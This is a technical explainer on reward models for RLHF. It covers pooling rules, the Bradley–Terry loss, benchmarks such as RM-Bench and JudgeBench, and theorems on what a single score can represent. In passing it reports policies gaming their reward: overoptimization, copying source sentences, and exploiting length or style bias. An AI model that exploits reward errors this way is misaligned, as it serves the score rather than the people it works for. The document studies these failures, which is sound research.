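# Reward model architecture and what rewards can represent

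## What a reward model is and where its score is read

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score predicting how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human comparisons between responses, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score higher.

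*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics and code, developers now also train on the result. Preference training mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. In preference training, the policy learns about human judgment through the score, so it cannot learn a distinction that doesn't affect the score. The score misses some distinctions because of the human data and others because of the network's design: where the designers read the score, whether the reward model shares its network with other models, and how large that network is.

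### From text to a number

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and the response "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408." The reward model joins the two into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. A special end token usually closes the sequence.

The tokens enter the backbone, a language model already trained to predict the next token in large amounts of text, with its output layer removed. The backbone assigns each token a vector and revises the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer's output vector at each position is that position's hidden state. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers.

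In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. GPT-style models use causal attention, which Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes as a one-way mechanism in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the example, the hidden state at "340" can depend on the prompt and on "17 × 20 =", but it can't depend on "408", whatever the model's weights are. Only the hidden state at the final position can depend on the whole response.

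A readout turns the hidden states into a score. It begins with pooling, which reduces many vectors to one. If the hidden states are h₁ to hₙ, the common rules are these:

- Last-token pooling keeps hₙ and drops the rest.
- Mean pooling takes the average, (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, β₁h₁ + … + βₙhₙ. The weights are positive and sum to one. Each βₜ is proportional to exp(a·hₜ), and training sets the vector a.

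The plain average can be taken over different sets of tokens. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) averages over only the response tokens inside its own model, but over the prompt and response together in its baseline.

The reward head then maps the pooled vector z to the score. A linear head computes r = w·z + b, with one learned weight for each entry of z. Some designs add a small hidden layer between z and the score. On the GPT-2 model above, a linear head has 1,280 weights, while the backbone has 774 million parameters. Training normally adjusts the backbone along with the head, so the backbone can learn to carry information to the position where the head reads it. Much of the argument about pooling depends on how well the backbone learns to do this, which is an empirical question.

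Last-token pooling with a linear head is the default. Miao and colleagues call it the dominant paradigm, and Lambert's chapter *Reward Modeling* gives it as the standard implementation. The design is older than reward models for text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used it in 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which introduced the first GPT. To reuse one pretrained network for many classification tasks with as few changes as possible, they fed the last layer's vector at the last token into an added linear layer. For multiple-choice questions, they ran the question through the network separately with each candidate answer and compared the outputs, which is already close to what a reward model does.

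A year later, Ziegler and colleagues initialized their reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final output vector, citing the GPT paper for the choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also added a randomly initialized linear head. vLLM, a common program for running trained models, still uses the last token when GPT-2 serves as a classifier. The last-token default therefore came to reward modeling from text classification, where researchers chose it for economy and reuse rather than because of how evidence of quality spreads through a response.

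### The Bradley–Terry loss

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. Comparisons are easier to collect, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns them into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p > 0 and that people prefer A to B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

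P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the person had chosen the other response, the difference would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training changes the weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of this push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little effect.

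The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The formula also allows for disagreement. In their summarization task, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and a model of preference has to assign sensible probabilities when people disagree.

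### How a policy uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, making high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues gave one reward for each finished summary and none along the way. Like Ziegler and colleagues, they trained on the score minus a penalty:

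R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and π₀ is the model the policy started from. The penalty grows as the policy makes a response more probable than π₀ did, and β sets the penalty's strength. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the penalty is partly meant to keep the policy near the range of text where the reward model is valid.

The penalty is necessary because optimization selects for errors in the score. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If eight responses are equally good, best-of-8 returns the one with the most favorable error, and that error tends to be larger with eighty responses. Reinforcement learning also selects for errors. If a confident closing sentence raises the score without improving the response, training makes such sentences more common, because the update depends on the score and not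 on why it was high. As the policy changes, it also produces text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's errors on such text are likely to be bigger. Collecting new human comparisons during training helps in some tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarization, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed set of comparisons 71% of the time. On simple style tasks, the two approaches did about equally well.

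Some errors come from the labelers rather than the network. The same team's summarization policies became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source text. The team suspects that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model of any architecture that predicted those labelers perfectly would also favor copying.

### The design choices

| Choice | Usual design | Alternatives |
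|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Last token | Mean pooling, attention pooling |
| Source of the score | Reward head | Probabilities that language models give to the response |
| Backbone | Separate from the policy | Shared with the policy or with other reward models |
| Number of heads | One | Several, for example one for correctness and one for verbosity |
| Responses in the input | One | Two or more side by side |
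| Size | No fixed rule | Smaller or larger than the policy |

A model with a reward head is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no reward head and comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its score for a response is, up to a scaling factor, the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the model before training. If training doubles a response's probability, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, before scaling.

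When a general language model acts as a judge, it usually receives the prompt and two responses in one input, compares the responses in writing and names a winner. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1%.

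Designers can also read a score at more than one place. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether the final answer will be right, and process reward models, which score each step of a solution where it ends. Both can use the same kind of small head as the default design, but their training labels differ. An outcome model's training data gives every token the label of the final answer, so a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly is still labeled correct.

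### Three kinds of limit

A reward model design has a representational limit when no setting of its parameters can express a particular judgment. For example, if a designer read the score from the hidden state at the first token of the response, causal attention would prevent the score from depending on any later token. Two responses to the same prompt that begin with the same token would then always receive the same score, however much data the designer collected. Similarly, a model that gives each response one fixed score cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

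Where a reward model reads its score gives it an inductive bias, a tendency to detect some features more readily than others. The hidden state at the last token can in principle reflect an arithmetic slip ten lines earlier, since attention reaches back that far. Miao and colleagues argue that in practice last-token pooling picks up evidence near the end, such as a wrong conclusion, but often misses earlier flaws, while mean pooling captures qualities of the whole text but dilutes a local flaw in a long response. They call this a structural bottleneck. Causal attention alone doesn't support a term that strong, because a network that often misses an early error may still be able to learn to catch it with different data or training.

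A reward model that does well on ordinary tests can still be severely exploitable when a policy is optimized against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty, and had people compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but past a certain point more optimization made them worse, which is called overoptimization. Eventually the reward model's score became negatively correlated with human preference.

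Length shows how a moderate bias in a reward model can give a policy an easy way to raise its score. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, the team's later reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Policies trained with human feedback did write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of their advantage over 6.7-billion-parameter policies trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

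### Two kinds of reordering

Whether order should affect the score also depends on what is reordered. Reordering words within a response should often change the score, because "Anna left Tom" and "Tom left Anna" make different claims. Stiennon and colleagues tested a similar case by reversing the roles of the people in reference summaries, and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Reordering the steps of a solution should matter only if one step depends on another.

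The order of candidate responses should not change which one ranks highest. Order can affect the result only when several candidates share one input, because causal attention lets the second candidate's hidden states depend on the first but not the reverse. A reward model that scores each response in a separate pass avoids this problem. Radford and colleagues had the same problem in 2018 when comparing two sentences for similarity, so they ran both orders through the network and added the two resulting vectors before the linear layer.

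### Measuring a reward model

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response scores higher, by any margin. Random guessing gets 50%. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a released reward model scored three statements about Schrödinger's cat. A correct statement, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is false, scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Pairwise accuracy counts the correct statement's 0.01 lead over the short false one as a full success, and its loss to the longer one as a failure.

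*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 350 pairs of responses to hard questions: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The team sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, they are similar in style and differ mostly in correctness. The reward models the team tested in 2024 scored between 59% and 64%.

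At 65% accuracy on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about five points either way, and in the coding part one pair changes the score by 2.4 points. The benchmark also scores judges and reward models differently. For a judge that reads both responses, Tan and colleagues run each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a reward model assigning random scores would score 50%.

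RM-Bench tests whether style outweighs correctness in a reward model's scores. For each of about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues obtained a correct and a wrong response, mostly from GPT-4o. For chat, they induced factual errors; for mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly and checked the results automatically. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

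| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Hard split, the right answer is always in the plainer style and the wrong answer in the richer one. A model that always scored the richer style higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. In 2024 the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its 70.1% average doesn't show that spread, so the Hard score is a better measure of style bias. The Hard split tests length bias much more strongly in chat than in code. In its most lopsided chat comparison, right answers are about 40 tokens long and wrong ones about 489, while the corresponding lengths in code are 503 and 658.

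Both benchmarks test reward models on fixed responses that other models wrote in advance, whereas a policy in training writes its own and shifts toward whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts policy performance, using four reward models trained on different preference data and the policies trained against them. Accuracy on RM-Bench correlated with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. With only four reward models, this is weak evidence that high accuracy on either benchmark carries over to training.

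## Mathematical results on last-token, mean and attention pooling

A reward model's benchmark accuracy reflects its training data, backbone and readout together. Algebra can isolate the readout's effect. Some results can be proved in a few lines and hold for any backbone. Others are theorems about transformers (attention-based networks such as GPT-2) and depend heavily on their assumptions.

### Pooling rules as combinations of token scores

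A linear head can score any single position as well as a pooled vector. The token score at position t, sₜ = w·hₜ + b, is the score the response would get if the head read only that position. Most pooling rules are ways of combining these token scores.

| Pooling rule | Pooled vector z | Score from a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token | hₙ | sₙ |
| Mean | (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Sum | h₁ + … + hₙ | s₁ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)b |
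| Max | The largest value in each entry | No formula in token scores |
| Attention | β₁h₁ + … + βₙhₙ | β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ |

Softmax turns the values a·hₜ into the attention weights βₜ. If a is still zero after training, all the weights equal 1/n and attention pooling becomes mean pooling.

The mean row follows from the fact that a dot product distributes over addition:

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]/n.

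The attention row works the same way because the weights sum to one. Max pooling differs because it takes the largest value of each entry separately. The first entry of z may come from token 3 and the second from token 40, so z may not match any token's hidden state.

The identity also fails once the head has a hidden layer, because a hidden layer applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, if two tokens have one-dimensional hidden states 1 and −1, and the head computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, then the head's output for the average hidden state is 0, but the average of its outputs for the two tokens is 1. Arguments that assume the reward is an average of token scores therefore don't apply to a model with mean pooling and a hidden layer in its head.

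### One fatal error in a long response

Suppose a response has 99 correct tokens and one serious error, such as a drug dose that is ten times too high. If each correct token scores +1 and the dose scores −20, the mean is (99 − 20)/100 = 0.79. A flawless 20-token answer whose tokens score 0.70 each has a mean of 0.70, so it ranks below the dangerous one. Doubling the amount of correct text around the error raises the dangerous response's mean to about 0.89.

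| | Flawed, 100 tokens | Flawed, sound text doubled | Flawless, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Sum of token scores | 79 | 178 | 14 |

Under mean pooling, the flawed response loses only if its fatal token scores below −(0.3n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. This threshold is −29 at 100 tokens and about −59 at 199, so a penalty that is large enough at one length is too small at some greater length.

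Sum pooling keeps the full −20 at any length, but adding 20 sound tokens cancels it, and the sum rises with length whenever the added tokens score above zero. Implicit reward models sum log-probability ratios over tokens, so the same is true of them. If the token scores stay the same, repeating an entire response doubles its sum but leaves its mean unchanged.

With a hidden layer in the head, mean pooling can still penalize a single fatal error in full. If one entry of the hidden state is 1 at the fatal error and 0 everywhere else, its average over n tokens is 1/n. A head that subtracts 2000·[ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.001)], where z is that average, then lowers the score by two points for a single fatal error in any response of up to 1,000 tokens. This requires the entry to stay very close to zero at every sound token. If it is 0.001 at each of 1,000 sound tokens, the average is also 0.001, and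 the head applies the whole penalty to a flawless response.

Last-token pooling does no averaging in the readout. If the backbone has carried evidence of the wrong dose to the final position, the score can be −20 or any other value. Otherwise, the final token looks as sound as its neighbors, so the response scores +1.

With attention pooling, the score is 1 − 21β, where β is the weight on the fatal token. Equal weights give β = 0.01 and a score of 0.79, the same as mean pooling. The flawed response's score falls below 0.70 once β passes 1/70, or about 0.014, which requires the fatal token's a·hₜ to exceed the others' by only 0.36. A gap of 4.6 gives the fatal token half the weight and lowers the score to −9.5. The pooling vector a must pick out errors rather than, say, confident closing phrases, and it can learn to do so only from the training data.

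Length eventually limits attention pooling too. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax over n items can give none of them a weight above exp(δ)/n, where δ is the gap between its largest and smallest inputs. If δ is bounded, every weight shrinks toward zero as n grows. In the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B language model, run on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, they found that δ averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average gap, a pooling layer could give one token out of 4,000 at most about 7% of the weight. That is still enough to push the flawed response below zero, and the error would stop deciding the comparison only beyond about 20,000 tokens. With the widest gap, that threshold would be far longer than any response people write. A trained pooling layer might have a different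 gap from Gemma's attention heads, but the bound seems unlikely to matter much for responses of ordinary length.

### When pooling ignores order

Addition gives the same total in any order, which is the source of the common claim that mean pooling ignores word order. The claim is exactly true under one condition: each token's vector must depend on that token alone. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, analyze models of this kind, called Deep Sets, which compute

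ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

The function φ encodes one element at a time, and ρ maps the sum of these encodings to an output. "Anna left Tom" and "Tom left Anna" get the same output whatever φ and ρ are. Adding a hidden layer to the head only changes ρ, so the two sentences still get the same output.

Attention alone doesn't add order either. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a transformer with neither a causal mask nor position information, each token's state depends only on the token itself and the proportions of the different tokens in the input. A zero therefore has the same state in the sequence 10 as in 1100, and so does a one. Reward models built on GPT-style backbones normally have both a causal mask and position information. Position information gives a token a different effect at place 5 than at place 50, and causal attention makes the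 hidden states depend on order before any pooling.

Mean pooling with a linear head can distinguish a claim followed by its retraction from the same two statements in reverse order. Suppose a response makes a false claim in ten tokens and then withdraws it in ten more. Causal attention prevents the claim's hidden states from depending on the retraction, so the claim's tokens score −2 each whether or not a retraction follows. The retraction's hidden states can depend on the claim, so if the backbone has learned what a retraction does, those tokens can score +2 each, and the mean is 0. If the retraction comes first, it has nothing to withdraw, so its tokens score 0. The claim that follows is never withdrawn, its tokens score −2 each, and the mean is −1.

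Mean pooling, however, limits how much a late retraction can repair the score, because the retraction contributes only through its own tokens. If token scores lie between −M and M, replacing the last k tokens of an n-token response moves the mean by at most 2Mk/n. A five-token ending such as "I invented all of this" can therefore shift the score of a 1,000-token response by at most 0.5% of the full range. Last-token pooling has no such cap, because the final state can depend on both the claim and its withdrawal. This difference between the two rules is unrelated to ignoring token order.

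### Sensitivity bounds for each pooling rule

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, offer what they describe as the first theoretical treatment of pooling in transformers. They take an input, change it by a total amount of at most ε, and ask how likely the pooled vector is to move by more than σ. Their theorem puts a ceiling γ on that probability:

γ = (ε/σ) · K · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂.

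Here d is the width of the vectors, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the sizes of the network's weights. K is 1/√n for mean pooling, 1 for last-token pooling, √n for sum pooling and √min(n, d) for max pooling. The proof bounds how much one attention block can amplify a small change in its input, multiplies that by how much the pooling rule can amplify the result, and then applies Markov's inequality, which turns a bound on size into a bound on probability.

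Mean pooling dilutes a change to a single token's hidden state at a rate of 1/n, not the 1/√n in the theorem. The theorem measures a change by its total size across all positions, the square root of the sum of the squares. If 100 hidden states each move by 0.1 in the same direction, the total change is 1 and the mean moves by 0.1, which matches the bound of 1/√100. If only one state moves, by 1, the total change is again 1, but the mean moves by only 0.01. A single fatal error corresponds to the second case, so in this example it moves the mean by a tenth of what the bound allows.

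The constant C₁ complicates the comparison across lengths, because it contains n as well:

C₁ = 1 + ‖W_O‖ √H · max over heads of ‖W_V‖ · [4nB²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√(d/H) + 1].

The W's are the block's weight matrices, H is the number of attention heads and B limits the size of the input vectors. Since C₁ grows roughly in proportion to n, the complete bounds all grow with response length, like √n for mean pooling, n for last-token pooling and n^(3/2) for sum pooling. With 12 heads, 768-dimensional vectors, a 500-token input and every matrix norm and B set to 1, C₁ is about 870. Since γ bounds a probability, it is informative only when it is below 1. For last-token pooling in this example, that requires ε to be less than about σ/1,700.

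Ennadir and colleagues call γ a measure of expressivity, but a model that returned the same vector for every input would satisfy the definition with γ = 0. The theorem limits how far apart a network can push two similar inputs but gives no lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that last-token pooling will separate a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. It also doesn't establish which judgments any pooling rule can or can't represent. Ennadir and colleagues describe the bounds as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. When they added random noise to inputs, sum pooling reacted strongly while mean pooling stayed stable, which gives some empirical support for the ordering of those two rules. The formal analysis covers one attention block. For deeper models, they multiply the bounds of successive layers, which makes the upper bound even looser.

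### Distinct responses with nearly identical final states

With last-token pooling, one vector must hold everything relevant about a response. Barbero and colleagues proved that this vector can become nearly identical for two different sequences, an effect they call representational collapse. Their theorem compares a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence with its last token repeated once. As n grows, the final hidden states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close.

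This happens because softmax weights shrink as the sequence gets longer. In a long sequence of n tokens, the additional token receives a weight of roughly 1/n and barely changes the weights on the others, so the attention output at the final position is nearly the same with or without it. The same happens in each later layer.

The theorem has three conditions:

- All token vectors have bounded size.
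- The final token is the same in both sequences. Each layer adds a position's own vector back to its output, so two different final tokens would keep their states apart.
- The influence of position information fades to zero with distance. Without this condition the argument can fail, and the paper gives an example with alternating ones and zeros whose attention weights never converge.

The two states are arbitrarily close but not equal, so in exact arithmetic a large enough weight in the head could still separate them. But language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Once the states differ by less than the rounding error, the computer stores the same vector for both and no head can tell them apart. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near machine precision at a length of about 50 when the input was a string of ones. With varied digits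 the states also converged, but later, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them well separated. Ordinary prose is much more like varied digits than a string of ones, so the length of 50 is little evidence about typical responses.

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) later proved a result that doesn't need the fading-position condition, which they argue standard applications of language models don't satisfy at all. For any tolerance ε, a given model has a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of a sequence's tokens, while keeping its length and last token the same, moves the output by at most ε, however long the sequence is. Reward models usually meet the last-token condition because they close every response with the same end token. If δ were 1% for some tolerance, a single wrong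 digit in a 200-token input couldn't move the output by more than that tolerance.

The theorem assumes position information of bounded size, which covers the common rotary and sinusoidal methods. It doesn't cover attention whose inputs grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, or a model that writes out reasoning whose length grows with the input. It also doesn't give the size of δ, which determines whether the effect matters. Pasten and colleagues tested for the effect with 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one token changed to create a syntax error, and asked language models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct responded differently to the two versions in 21% of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more sensitive. The team only prompted these models and didn't train them to find errors,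 so the test shows what a pretrained backbone passes to its final position by default, which preference training could change.

The same team changed digits at different places in a string of zeros. Changes near the end affected the next prediction most, and early changes had almost no effect. This fits the claim by Miao and colleagues that last-token pooling favors evidence near the end. It fits less well with another result in the 2024 paper by Barbero and colleagues. They counted the routes by which information can travel through the layers to the final position and found that early tokens have far more routes than later ones. In their tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 was indeed better at copying the first digit of a long sequence than the last. But counting routes gives only an upper bound, and how much information each route carries depends on training. So the mathematics doesn't settle whether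 a reward model is more likely to miss an early flaw or a late one.

### How fast the final state loses one token

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, put a rate on the loss. In a fixed transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last moves the output at the final position by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1)/n,

where C depends on the model but not on the input. The first layer contributes 1/n, because no token can receive much more weight than that. Each further layer can add a logarithmic factor, since by then the change has leaked into many intermediate positions and the final position attends to all of them. The rate is tight. Qiao and colleagues constructed transformers that reach it, up to a constant, by spreading their attention evenly.

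Last-token pooling therefore dilutes the effect of a single token too, because the backbone averages over tokens before the readout. The theorem also bounds mean pooling, because it applies to the state at every position. Summing the possible changes and dividing by n gives at most a constant times (ln n)^L/n. For one altered token in a very long response, the upper bounds for the two pooling rules differ by a single logarithmic factor. The contrast between 1 and 1/√n in the bounds from Ennadir and colleagues doesn't carry over to this case.

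For a 36-layer backbone like the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the bound's factor of (ln n)³⁵/n keeps rising until ln n reaches 35, which is more than 10¹⁵ tokens. At the length of any real response, the bound therefore allows one token to have a large effect on the final state. The theorem rules out perfect sensitivity at unlimited length but doesn't establish what a deep network does with 500 tokens.

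Trained models also seem to learn to slow the mixing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text. This token carries little content, so a head that attends to it changes the other states very little. When they removed the token from Gemma 7B's input and changed one word, the change spread much further through the network. They argue that this attention pattern keeps hidden states from blending together as models get deeper and contexts longer.

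In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a GPT-style model with randomly initialized weights, two different inputs have different final states with probability 1, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The proof covers all inputs up to a fixed maximum length and assumes smooth activation functions. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two inputs with the same final state. The smallest distances were far above 10⁻⁶, their threshold for counting two states as the same.

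Both results can hold because two states can differ without being far apart. States that differ by 10⁻¹² in exact arithmetic are identical in bf16, and Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, the rounding of a model to fewer bits, among the ways to create collisions. Their result still matters for reward models because it means the final state normally holds enough information to identify the whole response, though it doesn't establish whether a small head can use that information. Their method for recovering the text uses the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

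### What a flexible backbone can make up for

If training can change the backbone freely, the pooling rule rules out very little. Let R be any scoring function, including one that catches every fatal error. Last-token pooling can produce it if the backbone computes R at the final position. Mean pooling with a linear head can also produce it, if the backbone sets the token scores to

sₜ = t · R(x₁…xₜ) − (t − 1) · R(x₁…xₜ₋₁).

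A mean-pooled model can reproduce a last-token reward R by giving token t the score sₜ = t · R(x₁…xₜ) − (t − 1) · R(x₁…xₜ₋₁). Causal attention allows this because each sₜ depends only on the tokens up to t. The scores sum to n · R(x₁…xₙ) because the other terms cancel, so their mean is R(x₁…xₙ). Conversely, a last-token model can imitate mean pooling with one more attention layer that weights all positions equally. Attention pooling reduces to mean pooling when a = 0.

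The formula also shows how large the compensating token scores must be. Suppose the score should be 0.8 through the first 99 tokens and drop to −1 when the fatal error arrives at token 100. Under mean pooling, the score of token 100 has to be −100 − 99 × 0.8 = −179.2. Under last-token pooling, it only has to be −1. Mean pooling can express the judgment, but the backbone has to learn token scores that grow in magnitude with position, and nothing about the task suggests such scores. When the backbone is trained along with the head, the pooling rule is therefore mostly an inductive bias.

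The training signal shows where the bias comes from. When training raises a response's score, the push on each hidden state is the derivative of the score with respect to that state:

- Last-token pooling pushes hₙ by w and leaves every other final-layer state alone. Earlier tokens receive a signal only through the attention layers beneath.
- Mean pooling pushes every state by w/n, so each token in a preferred response moves toward a higher score, including any token that contains a mistake.
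- Attention pooling pushes hₜ by βₜw + βₜ(sₜ − r)a, where r is the response's score. The second term raises the weight of tokens that score above the response as a whole and lowers the weight of those below it. For a rejected response the signs reverse, and low-scoring tokens gain weight.

A last-token model thus has to learn to carry early evidence to the final token before it can use it, while a mean-pooled model initially weights all tokens equally. Controlled comparisons are needed to determine which of these reduces accuracy more on real preference data.

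The bias becomes a limit when the backbone is frozen, because training then sets only the head and perhaps the vector a. If two responses have the same average hidden state, no head of any depth can separate them under mean pooling, and the same is true of last-token pooling if their final hidden states match. Exact matches are rare, but a linear head can also fail on responses whose pooled states differ, if no single direction w ranks them correctly. All the experiments by Ennadir and colleagues used frozen backbones, a restriction they acknowledge, so their results probably overstate how much the pooling rule matters in a fully trained reward model. One of their findings illustrates the compensation argument on a small scale. When they let a model built on Mistral 7B learn a weight for each position, the weights became nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the final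 token for next-token prediction.

Finite precision limits which score differences a reward model can represent, even with full training. Between 4 and 8, neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. The two short statements about Schrödinger's cat in RM-Bench scored 4.48 and 4.47. In bf16 both would round to 4.46875, so a narrow but correct ranking would become a tie. Computing the head in a 32-bit format avoids this tie, but it can't restore a difference that the backbone has already rounded away.

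Wagstaff and colleagues proved that a Deep Sets model needs a pooled vector with at least M entries to represent every continuous, order-independent function of M real numbers. With one entry fewer, there are functions on which the model's worst-case error is no better than that of always answering 0. Text has a finite vocabulary, so a single number can in principle record how often each token occurs, but the obvious encoding takes about 150,000 digits for 50,000 token types and up to 1,000 tokens.

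With finite precision, a counting argument shows that some responses must share a pooled vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that a transformer with limited precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs of a given length. The argument also applies to a readout. A pooled vector of 1,280 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ values. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more possible responses than that once the length passes about 1,300 tokens, so some of them must share a vector and a score, regardless of the pooling rule or training. However, almost all of those responses are random strings of tokens. For text that a policy would plausibly write, a frozen backbone or a rounded score is likely to cause problems much sooner.

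## Proofs and tests of what one score per response cannot express

A flexible backbone can make up for almost any pooling rule, but the output is still a single number. A reward model that scores each response separately puts all the responses to a prompt in one order, and some patterns of human preference don't fit any order.

### Why separate scores force a ranking

A reward model that gives each response one score can only represent transitive preferences, because if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). It cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because r(A) would have to exceed itself. This holds for any backbone, pooling rule or amount of data. It also holds for any formula that turns scores into probabilities, as long as the formula makes the higher-scoring response more likely to be preferred.

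Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a scoring function can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They count A as preferred to B when more than half of people choose A, and they assume no exact ties. When there is no cycle, scoring each response by the number of others it beats produces the majority's order.

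They also showed that it is enough to look for cycles of three. In a longer cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and so on back to A. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

### The cycle test for Bradley–Terry scores

The Bradley–Terry model has to get the percentages right as well as the order. Under this model, the log-odds of A over B,

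ℓ(A, B) = log[P(A preferred to B)/P(B preferred to A)],

equal r_A − r_B. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that scores matching all the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. One direction is immediate, because the scores cancel: (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. For the other direction, set one response's score to 0 and find each remaining score by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons. Zero sums guarantee that every chain to the same response gives the same score.

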